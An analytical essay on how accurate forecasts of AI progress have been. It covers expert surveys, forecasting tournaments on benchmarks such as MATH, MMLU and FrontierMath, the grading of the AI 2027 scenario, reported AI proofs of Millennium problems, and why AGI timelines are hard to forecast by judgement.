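The 2022 respondents look much worse, since nine feats came sooner than they expected and none came later. But Alexander graded them in 2023, and the earliest median they gave for any feat on the list was 2024, so no feat could yet have come later than expected.

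The size of the errors is harder to excuse, since eight of the nine feats came before the 90% range had begun. Three had already happened when the survey went out. Respondents expected a program to reach the World Series standard in poker in 2027, for example, although Pluribus had beaten leading professionals in 2019. Some may have assumed that the survey wouldn't ask about feats already achieved, but this can't explain their answers on five others, which they placed four to ten years away. Alexander's judges ruled that ChatGPT, which appeared three months after the survey closed, had achieved all five.

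The 2022 respondents were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would achieve the feats. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. They expected AI to master Angry Birds first, but it still hadn't a year later. Even after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the 2023 respondents gave dates for the 32 repeated tasks that were on average only one year earlier than the 2022 dates, and for 11 of those tasks their dates were later.

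Physical tasks have taken longer to automate than expected. The date forecast in 2016 for folding laundry passed without a robot that could do it as well as the best humans. In 2024 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot that could take clothes out of a dryer and fold them, which is an advance but doesn't meet that standard. In 2023 respondents still expected robots to fold laundry within ten years and to wire a new house in 17.

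Some of the verdicts are open to argument. DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of human StarCraft players in 2019, but Alexander counts "beat the best" as unmet because it never beat the very best. He marks speech transcription as achieved in 2022 when grading the 2016 forecasts, but as unachieved when grading the 2022 forecasts. ChatGPT can plausibly explain a move in a game, but its explanation may have nothing to do with why a program chose the move. The survey asked about feasibility, so a feat that no large lab has tried might already count. Few of the best-resourced labs have much reason to spend a year on Angry Birds, so the researchers may have been less wrong about it than he judged.

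### Mathematics

The largest errors have been in mathematics. In 2016 the median respondent expected AI to match the best Putnam competitors in 2051. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, compared with a best human score of 90. DeepSeek arranged the marking itself, and the problems had been public for almost a year, but 2051 would still be far too late even if one discounted this result and waited for one without these weaknesses.

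The median forecast for AI producing theorems worthy of a top journal moved from 2066 to 2037 and then, in 2023, back to about 2045. In May 2026 mathematicians examined an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. One of them writes in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that they would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation" if a person had submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*. This is one mathematician's opinion of one proof, and the milestone seems to require producing such theorems repeatedly.

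The hardest mathematical task on the list was to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In 2023, respondents expected AI to do this in 2050. In the December 2024 round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, respondents expected it in about 2054, according to Todd. The forecast moved slightly later even though AI had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024.

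Other forecasters expected it sooner. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027, which would give him a Brier score of about 0.86 if the event has now happened. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the breakthrough in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

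On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The problem is to determine whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", with some quantity such as the speed becoming infinite. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can blow up. In the proof, a vortex spirals inwards and stretches, and its speed grows without limit while its total energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at once and exchanged some 2.7 million messages, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Says Internal AI System Solved Longstanding Navier-Stokes Problem* (2026).

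The Clay Institute's official description of the Navier–Stokes problem lists four statements, and proving any one of them counts as a solution. OpenAI claims to have proved the two that allow a smooth outside force to push the fluid. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that most people who talk about the problem mean the versions without such a force. So OpenAI may have met the official terms while leaving open the question that many mathematicians cared about most.

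OpenAI also supplied a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which software can check every logical step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that this check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. But Lean can only confirm that the code proves the statement written in the file, and a person still has to confirm that this statement matches the real problem. The written proof is 166 pages long. Experts quoted in *AI реши задача на 90 години* think it is technically correct but have learned little from it, and one says it was not written for people.

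On 11 September the Clay Institute said that the problem "has apparently been settled", but it has not accepted the solution for the prize, which OpenAI says it will not claim. The rules require publication in a refereed journal and then two years of scrutiny, according to Port's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*. In early December the proof was still less confidently verified than a more recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, which relays a BBC report.

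On 6 October, OpenAI followed the Navier–Stokes proof with 722 mathematical manuscripts by the same unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many come with Lean proofs, which software can check. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Todd's claim that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October is too confident about the manuscripts that no software has checked, and a correct proof can still be of a minor result.

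The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, has stronger support. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he had found the proof with the company's model Claude. Port reports that several independent mathematicians and the Mathlib Initiative, an organisation that checks formal proofs, have since confirmed it in a joint statement. On the same day as the announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a paper claiming that a fluid can blow up without outside force. About a week later, nobody outside their team had checked that claim, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

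Whether AI has met the survey's milestone depends partly on how much human help the milestone allows. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* recounts that Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and Claude supplied key steps, some of which he admitted he did not yet fully understand. OpenAI's agents seem to have worked with much less guidance, but Buckmaster says the company started its run after hearing of progress that he and his colleagues had made. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from the prompts he had typed into its coding tool. A strict judge could therefore require that AI solve a problem without human ideas and that mathematicians check the solution thoroughly. The survey's median would be right only if AI did not meet that standard until about 2054.

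## How accurate have scored forecasts of AI progress been?

Forecasting tournaments avoid some of the problems with surveys and famous predictions. Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys lose nothing by answering carelessly, and people remember famous predictions partly because they were bold. Tournament organisers fix the questions and deadlines beforehand, ask for probabilities, and often pay the most accurate participants.

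One of the first tournaments on AI ran from December 2018 to December 2019 on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Participants made 2,700 predictions on 100 questions. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports that their Brier score averaged 0.146 on the questions whose outcomes were known. Always saying 50% would have scored worse, at 0.25. A well-calibrated forecaster who always gave about 82% to the likelier answer would average 0.146, so the participants' predictions were clearly informative. How impressive this is depends on how hard the questions were.

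### Errors in opposite directions

In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned a forecasting tournament from Metaculus. It offered prize money and had 111 questions, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) checked whether the forecasters had expected too much AI progress or too little.

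Metaculus combines its users' forecasts on each question into one probability distribution. For each question, Prieto calculated the percentile where the actual result fell in that distribution. If forecasts are unbiased and well calibrated, the results should be spread evenly over the percentiles, with about as many in the top tenth as in the bottom tenth. Across all 69 questions, he found no evidence of bias.

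When he separated the questions by type, he found errors in both directions that roughly cancelled out, which had made the forecasts look unbiased overall. AI did better on benchmarks than the forecasters expected, but computing power and the number of new research papers grew more slowly than they expected. Economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, also came out slightly lower than forecast, though chance could explain that.

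Prieto gives reasons to doubt the conclusion that AI improves surprisingly fast while its effects on the world lag behind. One measure of computing power was a ranking of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. The number of papers that appear in six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The errors on benchmarks are probably more informative, since benchmarks at least measure AI.

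The forecasts were not very accurate either. About 70% of them beat a forecast that spread its probability evenly over the whole permitted range, which is a low bar. Their average log score, which is higher when more probability is placed near the true value, was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. Accuracy did not fall with longer deadlines or rise with more forecasters. When the forecasts overestimated progress, they were usually far off. The true value fell below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th, whereas if the forecasts were well calibrated, it would land in the higher range four times as often.

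One outside analysis of Metaculus's yes-or-no questions on AI called the site's performance "near chance". Metaculus replied that reaching this conclusion required either using a small sample of questions or believing that a Brier score of 0.207 is like a coin flip. A calibrated forecaster who gives about 71% to the likelier answer each time gets that score, which is better than a coin flip but not good enough to rely on a single forecast. According to Prieto, even Metaculus's own, larger analysis found that the site did worse on AI than on its questions as a whole.

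### Exams and competition mathematics

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, and each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000.

The largest surprise was on MATH, a set of competition math problems. The best AI score was 6.9% when the contest began. The forecasters expected it to rise to 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level, they expected 57.1% and AI reached about 68%. The forecasters had considered scores this high very unlikely on both benchmarks.

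The MATH result came from Minerva, a Google model, and appeared on the day of the deadline. Had the deadline been a day earlier, the forecast would have been too high, because the record was still about 7%. The error therefore looks partly like bad luck, but the forecasters were wrong about later dates too. They expected a score just over 50% in 2025, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly high, and AI reached that score three years early. He also paid about $2,500 for a forecast by Samotsvety, a group with a good track record, which gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3% even by 2026.

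Progress was slower than expected on robustness. The adversarial CIFAR-10 benchmark tests whether a system can still recognise images that have been slightly altered to fool it, and the score was somewhat lower than the 70.4% the forecasters expected. On the fourth benchmark, which tests whether a system can recognise actions in videos, the score was somewhat higher than the 73.0% they expected. They had given both results a reasonable probability. One year's result on one robustness benchmark is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to treat "AI progress" as a single quantity that people always underestimate.

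Hypermind's website also limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, so some may have looked more confident than they were. Eli Lifland, who took part and later helped write *AI 2027*, thought there was a 40% chance that this limit was the only reason the MMLU result fell outside his 90% range. He was fairly sure he would have been badly wrong on MATH even without the limit.

In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, with his reasons. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the MATH result of 69.6% fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result of 86.4% at his 66th. These were good forecasts, although the paper presents them as part of a pattern of experts being surprised. Since the MATH result fell below his median, he had expected slightly more progress there than occurred.

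He listed possible sources of improvement and estimated how much each might add. He forgot that larger models would also train on more data, but most of the improvements he listed did happen. Metaculus's combined forecast was about as good as his. Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, which was far too low for a second year. Steinhardt had pointed out at the time that combining two existing methods should give about 74%, so the forecasters could have avoided at least some of this error without foreseeing any breakthrough.

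### The 2022 tournament

In the summer and autumn of 2022, 169 people took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were superforecasters, and others were experts in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They made forecasts, then tried to persuade each other. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the Institute scored the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

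Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages. The Brier scores in the table treat each result as a yes-or-no event.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' Brier score | Experts' Brier score |
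|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.823 | 0.618 |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 0.861 | 0.563 |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.638 | 0.319 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.955 | 0.835 |

The worst possible score is 1. For the Olympiad, the superforecasters' score is (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955 and the experts' is (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835. On all four results, both groups would have scored better by forecasting 50%.

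The Brier score understates the difference between the two groups' Olympiad forecasts. The experts gave the event almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did, a large difference for anyone deciding whether to prepare for it. But the experts' forecast was still only 8.6%, and few people would have changed their plans because of it.

Some of the superforecasters' trouble with MATH came from not keeping up with the news. In their first round of forecasts, they gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55% in 2024, although Minerva reached 50.3% at about the time the tournament began. They raised their forecasts later, and may have run out of time in the first round. The AI experts seem to have known about Minerva sooner. A good general forecaster can learn about such results, but someone who works in the field is more likely to hear of them in time to use them.

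Across the whole tournament, however, experts were almost exactly as accurate as superforecasters on questions in the experts' own fields. Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. Both also overestimated progress in at least one technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median climate expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

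Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly, and both rules do well on such questions. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat trend extrapolation.

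The organisers had also hoped to learn whose views on the long-term risks deserved more trust. They compared participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions with their estimates of the probability of various catastrophes by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. People who worried a lot about the future were about as accurate in forecasting the next three years as people who didn't. One group may still be closer to the truth about the long-term risks, but the short-run results don't show which.

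The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

By late 2024 forecasters had several years of benchmark results to learn from, and they did better. The website AI Digest surveyed 421 people, who predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

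| Benchmark | What it tests | Score before the forecasts | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts' baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real faults in software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
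| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Epoch calls the median forecast mostly "on the money", with Cybench as the one exception. That is a little generous to the OSWorld forecast. Epoch corrected the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication, which means the forecast was almost 13 points too low. OSWorld's tasks also change over time, so comparing scores from two dates is unreliable.

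The starting scores changed while the survey was open, when OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score on FrontierMath to about 24% and on SWE-bench Verified to 71.7%. The median FrontierMath forecast was well below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and somewhat too high among those who answered afterwards. The overall median of 40% was almost exactly right partly because it combined these two errors.

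On Cybench, the median forecast was 20 points too low. Some participants said they thought the tasks sounded hard and didn't extrapolate the existing trend. Others said they expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, since a model that does well on a cybersecurity test might attract unwelcome attention. This second group misjudged the companies' incentives but may have had a reasonable view of what the models could do.

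The forecasters' largest error was on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they expected to be $16 billion at the end of 2025. It was $30.4 billion. AI Digest had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch estimates that the true starting figure was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, because revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8.

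A writer at Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI, scored answers to the same survey and found a similar pattern. In 2025, the forecasters were somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. One would expect the opposite errors from the common complaint that AI does well on tests and is less useful in practice.

They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where a "high" rating could mean that a model gives real help to someone with basic training. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the median forecast has a Brier score of 0.49 on the last question, compared with 0.16 and 0.12 on the first two. However, OpenAI decides these ratings itself, so forecasting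 them partly means predicting how cautious the company will be.

Some participants gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value. On SWE-bench Verified, 87% of these ranges contained it, so they were slightly too wide. The figure was 70% for Cybench and only 58% for revenue. Participants seem to have judged their own uncertainty fairly well on most benchmarks, but much less well on how fast a company's revenue could grow.

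The respondents were not typical people. Most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and X account, and half expected HLMI by 2030. That half predicted the benchmark results about as accurately as the other half. As Epoch points out, a person can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still think AGI is decades away if they believe the benchmarks measure only a small part of what AGI requires.

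### An expert panel, and a review in October 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel forecasts further ahead, so most of its questions haven't resolved yet. Its early results look much more like the 2022 tournament's than the AI Digest survey's.

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, panelists predicted the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming tasks. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, the score expected for 2030, soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

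The forecast error is real, but slightly less precise than the benchmark scores suggest. GPT-5.2 solved five of only 15 hard problems from the third quarter of 2025. Before that, the top four models had each solved at least one, and together they had solved three different problems. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so the forecasts for 2026 and 2030 differ by about three problems. The benchmark also uses new problems each quarter, which could be harder.

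The median doesn't show how much the panelists disagree. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% on these problems by 2030, so some people on the panel were not surprised. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half. The Institute hopes to see what the people who were right on early questions expect next, but the 2022 tournament gives little reason to think this will settle the long-run questions.

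In October 2026, Todd, who had joined the panel in August 2025, scored his own and other people's forecasts. He concludes that almost everyone had underestimated how fast AI would progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, he says, and experts did better.

His evidence includes his own FrontierMath forecast of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more than most panelists expected. AI reached 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected AI to be able to complete three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it could by April. They expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

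Some of the scores in these reviews can't be compared directly. Epoch's 40.7% on FrontierMath comes from its own tests on several hundred problems, about a quarter of them at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level. The 24% for o3 came from OpenAI's tests, while Epoch measured at most 18.7%. Todd's 40% for the end of 2025 matches Epoch's result, but he gives the later 94% without naming the version or level of the problems. On LiveCodeBench Pro, he gives 53% at the end of 2025, while the Institute gives 33% on the hard problems from the third quarter. He doesn't name a quarter or difficulty level, so the 20-point gap may only be due to different problems.

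Like Alexander's grading of the 2022 survey, Todd's review came before many of the deadlines, so it could show which forecasts were too low but not yet which were too high. Todd thinks one of his own forecasts, a median of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026, may prove too optimistic. His conclusion will probably still hold for mathematics, where AI beat the forecasts by years, but it is less certain for questions where AI is only a few months ahead.

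Todd's explanation of his errors seems more useful than his ranking. Early in 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fade, so his forecasts were often halfway between the two, but the faster trend continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When AI improves at a steady rate, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent the same improvement as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score rise from 2% to 4%, and so expects a score of 10% to rise to 12%, will forecast much too low. Todd says his forecasts improved once he had corrected both mistakes, by the end of 2025.

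### Grading a scenario by its speed

*AI 2027* has to be scored differently because it is a single scenario with dates but no probabilities. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares how long each change took in reality with how long it took in the scenario. The project estimated that overall progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a change that took a year in the scenario would have taken about a year and a half in reality.

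| Prediction | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading AI company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| When a leading company's value reached $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The team got 65% by averaging within each type of prediction and then across the types. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, mainly because seven of them were about computing power, which grew roughly on schedule. Both methods are reasonable, but the team preferred the first because it thought computing power was easier to predict and less informative about how capable AI had become.

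In a later 2026 update, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70% to 90%. Some of this rise may reflect faster progress, but the team had also dropped the older predictions, including those on benchmarks for mid-2025, so the bad miss on SWE-bench Verified no longer lowered the average. The worst remaining error was about how much the public would care about AI. The survey the team had chosen as its measure showed no increase, though the team thinks AI has become a much more prominent issue and that the survey may have been a poor measure. The scenario also predicted that the Chinese government would bring its AI projects together in mid-2026, which seems not to have happened.

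The scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, but he had moved his median later by publication, as Lifland explains on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The team therefore already thought that reality would more likely than not be slower than the scenario, so the gap between the actual pace and 100% doesn't measure how wrong they were. A pace of 70% to 90% is a fairly good result for such a detailed story, and better than most of the medians that Todd reviewed.

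The team also grades its own work and decides what counts as a success. Others can check its published numbers, but grading the vaguer parts of the story, such as whether AI agents were "impressive in theory" and unreliable in practice, takes a lot of judgement.

Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, praises it on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, as almost entirely right, and lists some exceptions. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict exports of AI chips to China in mid-2024 and AI to first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't come. This is an impressive record, though an inaccurate scenario would have attracted fewer readers, and its author might not have gone on to write a second one with a team.

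### What came later than expected, and counting the errors

Todd finds that he and most of the others whose forecasts he reviewed were right to expect AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026. In 2025 he wrote that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". This was an easy forecast in one sense, because big economies seldom change much in 18 months. But someone who had assumed that AI would transform the economy as soon as it could solve research mathematics would have been badly wrong.

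Forecasters expected other changes too soon. The median participant in the AI Digest survey thought 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. Some individual predictions were much further off. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so his Brier score on that question is 0.36. The programmer Victor Taelin wrongly predicted that his company would have AGI by the end of that year, and offered to bet on it. He defined AGI as a program that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could.

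On benchmarks, the underestimates are still larger and more common than the overestimates, at least since 2021. Counting each one as separate evidence would overstate how certain it is that forecasters are biased, because the same language models take all the tests, so the results are not independent. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld correlate closely with those on the other three benchmarks in its review.

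Experts in the 2022 tournament gave each of the four AI results a probability about two to four times as high as superforecasters did. Multiplying the four factors gives 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI, which would be overwhelming evidence if the results were independent. But if all four had the same cause, the evidence is closer to that of a single surprise, or between two and four to one.

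A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much dependence matters. If the errors on *n* questions have an average correlation of *r*, then their average is about as informative as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent errors. Suppose the correlation is 0.5, an invented but not extreme figure. Ten misses are then worth about 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred misses are worth only about two.

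The exercises also overlap. Steinhardt's forecasters and the participants in the 2022 tournament both predicted scores on MATH and MMLU, and Epoch's review and Todd's both include FrontierMath, so treating each exercise as independent evidence would count some surprises twice. Asking about ten more benchmarks in the same year would add little evidence. Results from later years, and on outcomes that depend less directly on the same models, such as revenue, employment and robotics, would better show whether forecasters tend to underestimate AI or mainly missed one unusually fast period.

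## Why is AGI so hard to forecast by judgement?

Nobody can yet score AGI forecasts against outcomes, as tournaments do with forecasts of benchmark results. By 2018, AI Impacts knew of about 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Researchers have instead looked for signs of problems in the predictions themselves, such as a suspicious preference for certain dates.

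In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) found 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI in a database of 257 statements about AI made since 1950. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. The dates varied widely, with gaps of fifty years between experts. Of the 62 predictions labelled "expert", 21 (34%) placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failures.

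They also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the expected death, so the theory fails as a general rule. A weak tendency is harder to rule out, because they didn't calculate how many predictions would fall in that range by chance.

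### A mislabelled column

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to rest on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their published data had no column for whether a person was an expert. They had apparently used a column headed "expert authority", which had 62 entries, the same as the number of "experts" in the paper. That column recorded how someone had arrived at a date, and it seems to have covered both experts who relied on intuition without giving reasons and non-experts who relied on what experts thought. Armstrong and Sotala agree there was a mistake.

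The comparison therefore counted many experts who gave reasons as non-experts. It counted the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel as non-experts, and Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article about Shakey, as an expert. Good and Kurzweil were in both groups. The similarity between the groups is therefore unsurprising, and it is almost no evidence about whether experts know more.

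Armstrong then recounted the predictions by the kind of person who made them. Grace published his figures:

| Group | AI 10 to 25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

These groups gave quite different answers. AGI researchers chose 10 to 25 years twice as often as other AI researchers did, and half of the "others" expected AI to take more than 75 years. Armstrong calls the data "incredibly sparse", so a few more people could change some of the percentages a lot. He thinks that every group except the "others" still favours dates 10 to 25 years ahead. That part of the original finding may still hold, although a cluster of predictions is less striking in a 15-year window than in a ten-year one. Always saying "twenty years" also isn't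 necessarily a mistake. The recount removes a reason for thinking that the experts' expertise makes no difference, but it doesn't show that they are right.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published by RAND in April 2026, still repeats the old claim that expert forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions", ten years after Grace's correction. Language models drafted most of the review, and its human authors then checked every reference. That check would confirm that the 2012 paper makes the claim, but it could easily miss a correction on another website.

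### Practice without feedback

A better argument in the 2012 paper draws on research into when experts develop good judgement, and doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about this, since Kahneman had spent much of his career studying the errors of intuition and Klein its successes. But in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* they agreed that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to be predictable and a good opportunity to learn its regularities.

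Chess masters have both. They learn to recognise some 50,000 to 100,000 patterns over about a decade of serious play. Klein's fellow researchers also studied nurses who could spot dangerous infections in newborn babies before blood tests came back positive, though at first the nurses couldn't explain how. Early in his career, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt just as sure about each new candidate. A forecaster's confidence is therefore poor evidence that the forecast is any good.

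Armstrong and Sotala combined this work with the psychologist James Shanteau's research on expert performance. Some of the conditions they list are easy to apply to AGI:

| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when | Forecasting AGI |
|---|---|---|
| The task repeats | The task is unique | AGI arrives once |
| They get feedback | They get none | None before AGI arrives |
| They can analyse the problem objectively | They have only subjective impressions | Mostly impressions |
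| They can break the problem into parts | They can't | Possible, but many forecasters don't |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors | People expect errors |

Armstrong and Sotala consider only the last condition clearly favourable.

Forecasters can get some feedback by predicting smaller, earlier events, as Todd did when he corrected his method for benchmarks. But habits that work on short-term questions may fail on long-term ones. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, by a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. Someone who correctly says 2% gets a Brier score of 0.0004 for each year without the catastrophe, while someone who calls it impossible gets a perfect score of 0. If it first happens in the fiftieth year, the first forecaster's average over the fifty years is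 0.0196 and the second's is 0.0200. A three-year tournament would rank the wrong forecaster first about 94% of the time.

There isn't much evidence on how well people forecast decades ahead. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' political and economic predictions fell towards chance about five years ahead. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* also cites a more encouraging result from 2023, in which experts forecasting slowly changing features of world politics 25 years ahead had a Brier score of 0.07. A calibrated forecaster would get that score by giving about 92% probability to the more likely answer each time. Long-range forecasts can therefore be accurate when things change slowly, but this offers little reassurance about forecasts of AI, which changes quickly.

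### Steady work and missing ideas

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish between progress that comes from "grind", meaning a lot of work and money, and progress that needs a new insight. People are fairly good at predicting grind. Project managers can often estimate how long a project will take, at least if they aren't working on it themselves, and announced release dates for video games are often too early but seldom wildly wrong.

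Insight is much harder to date. Armstrong and Sotala gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis in 2012. They thought a proof was unlikely to come soon because the problem had been open for so long, but that any predicted date would need much wider error bars than a forecast of steady work. They added that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem, because they know how hard insight is to predict.

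Suppose a project needs only steady work, and its managers expect it to take 20 years, give or take five. Now suppose another project needs one new idea, and each year there is a 5% chance that someone will have it. The average wait is again 20 years, but there is about a 10% chance that the idea comes within two years and about a 10% chance that it takes more than 45. So although 20 years is a useful summary of the first project's timing, it is a very poor summary of the second's.

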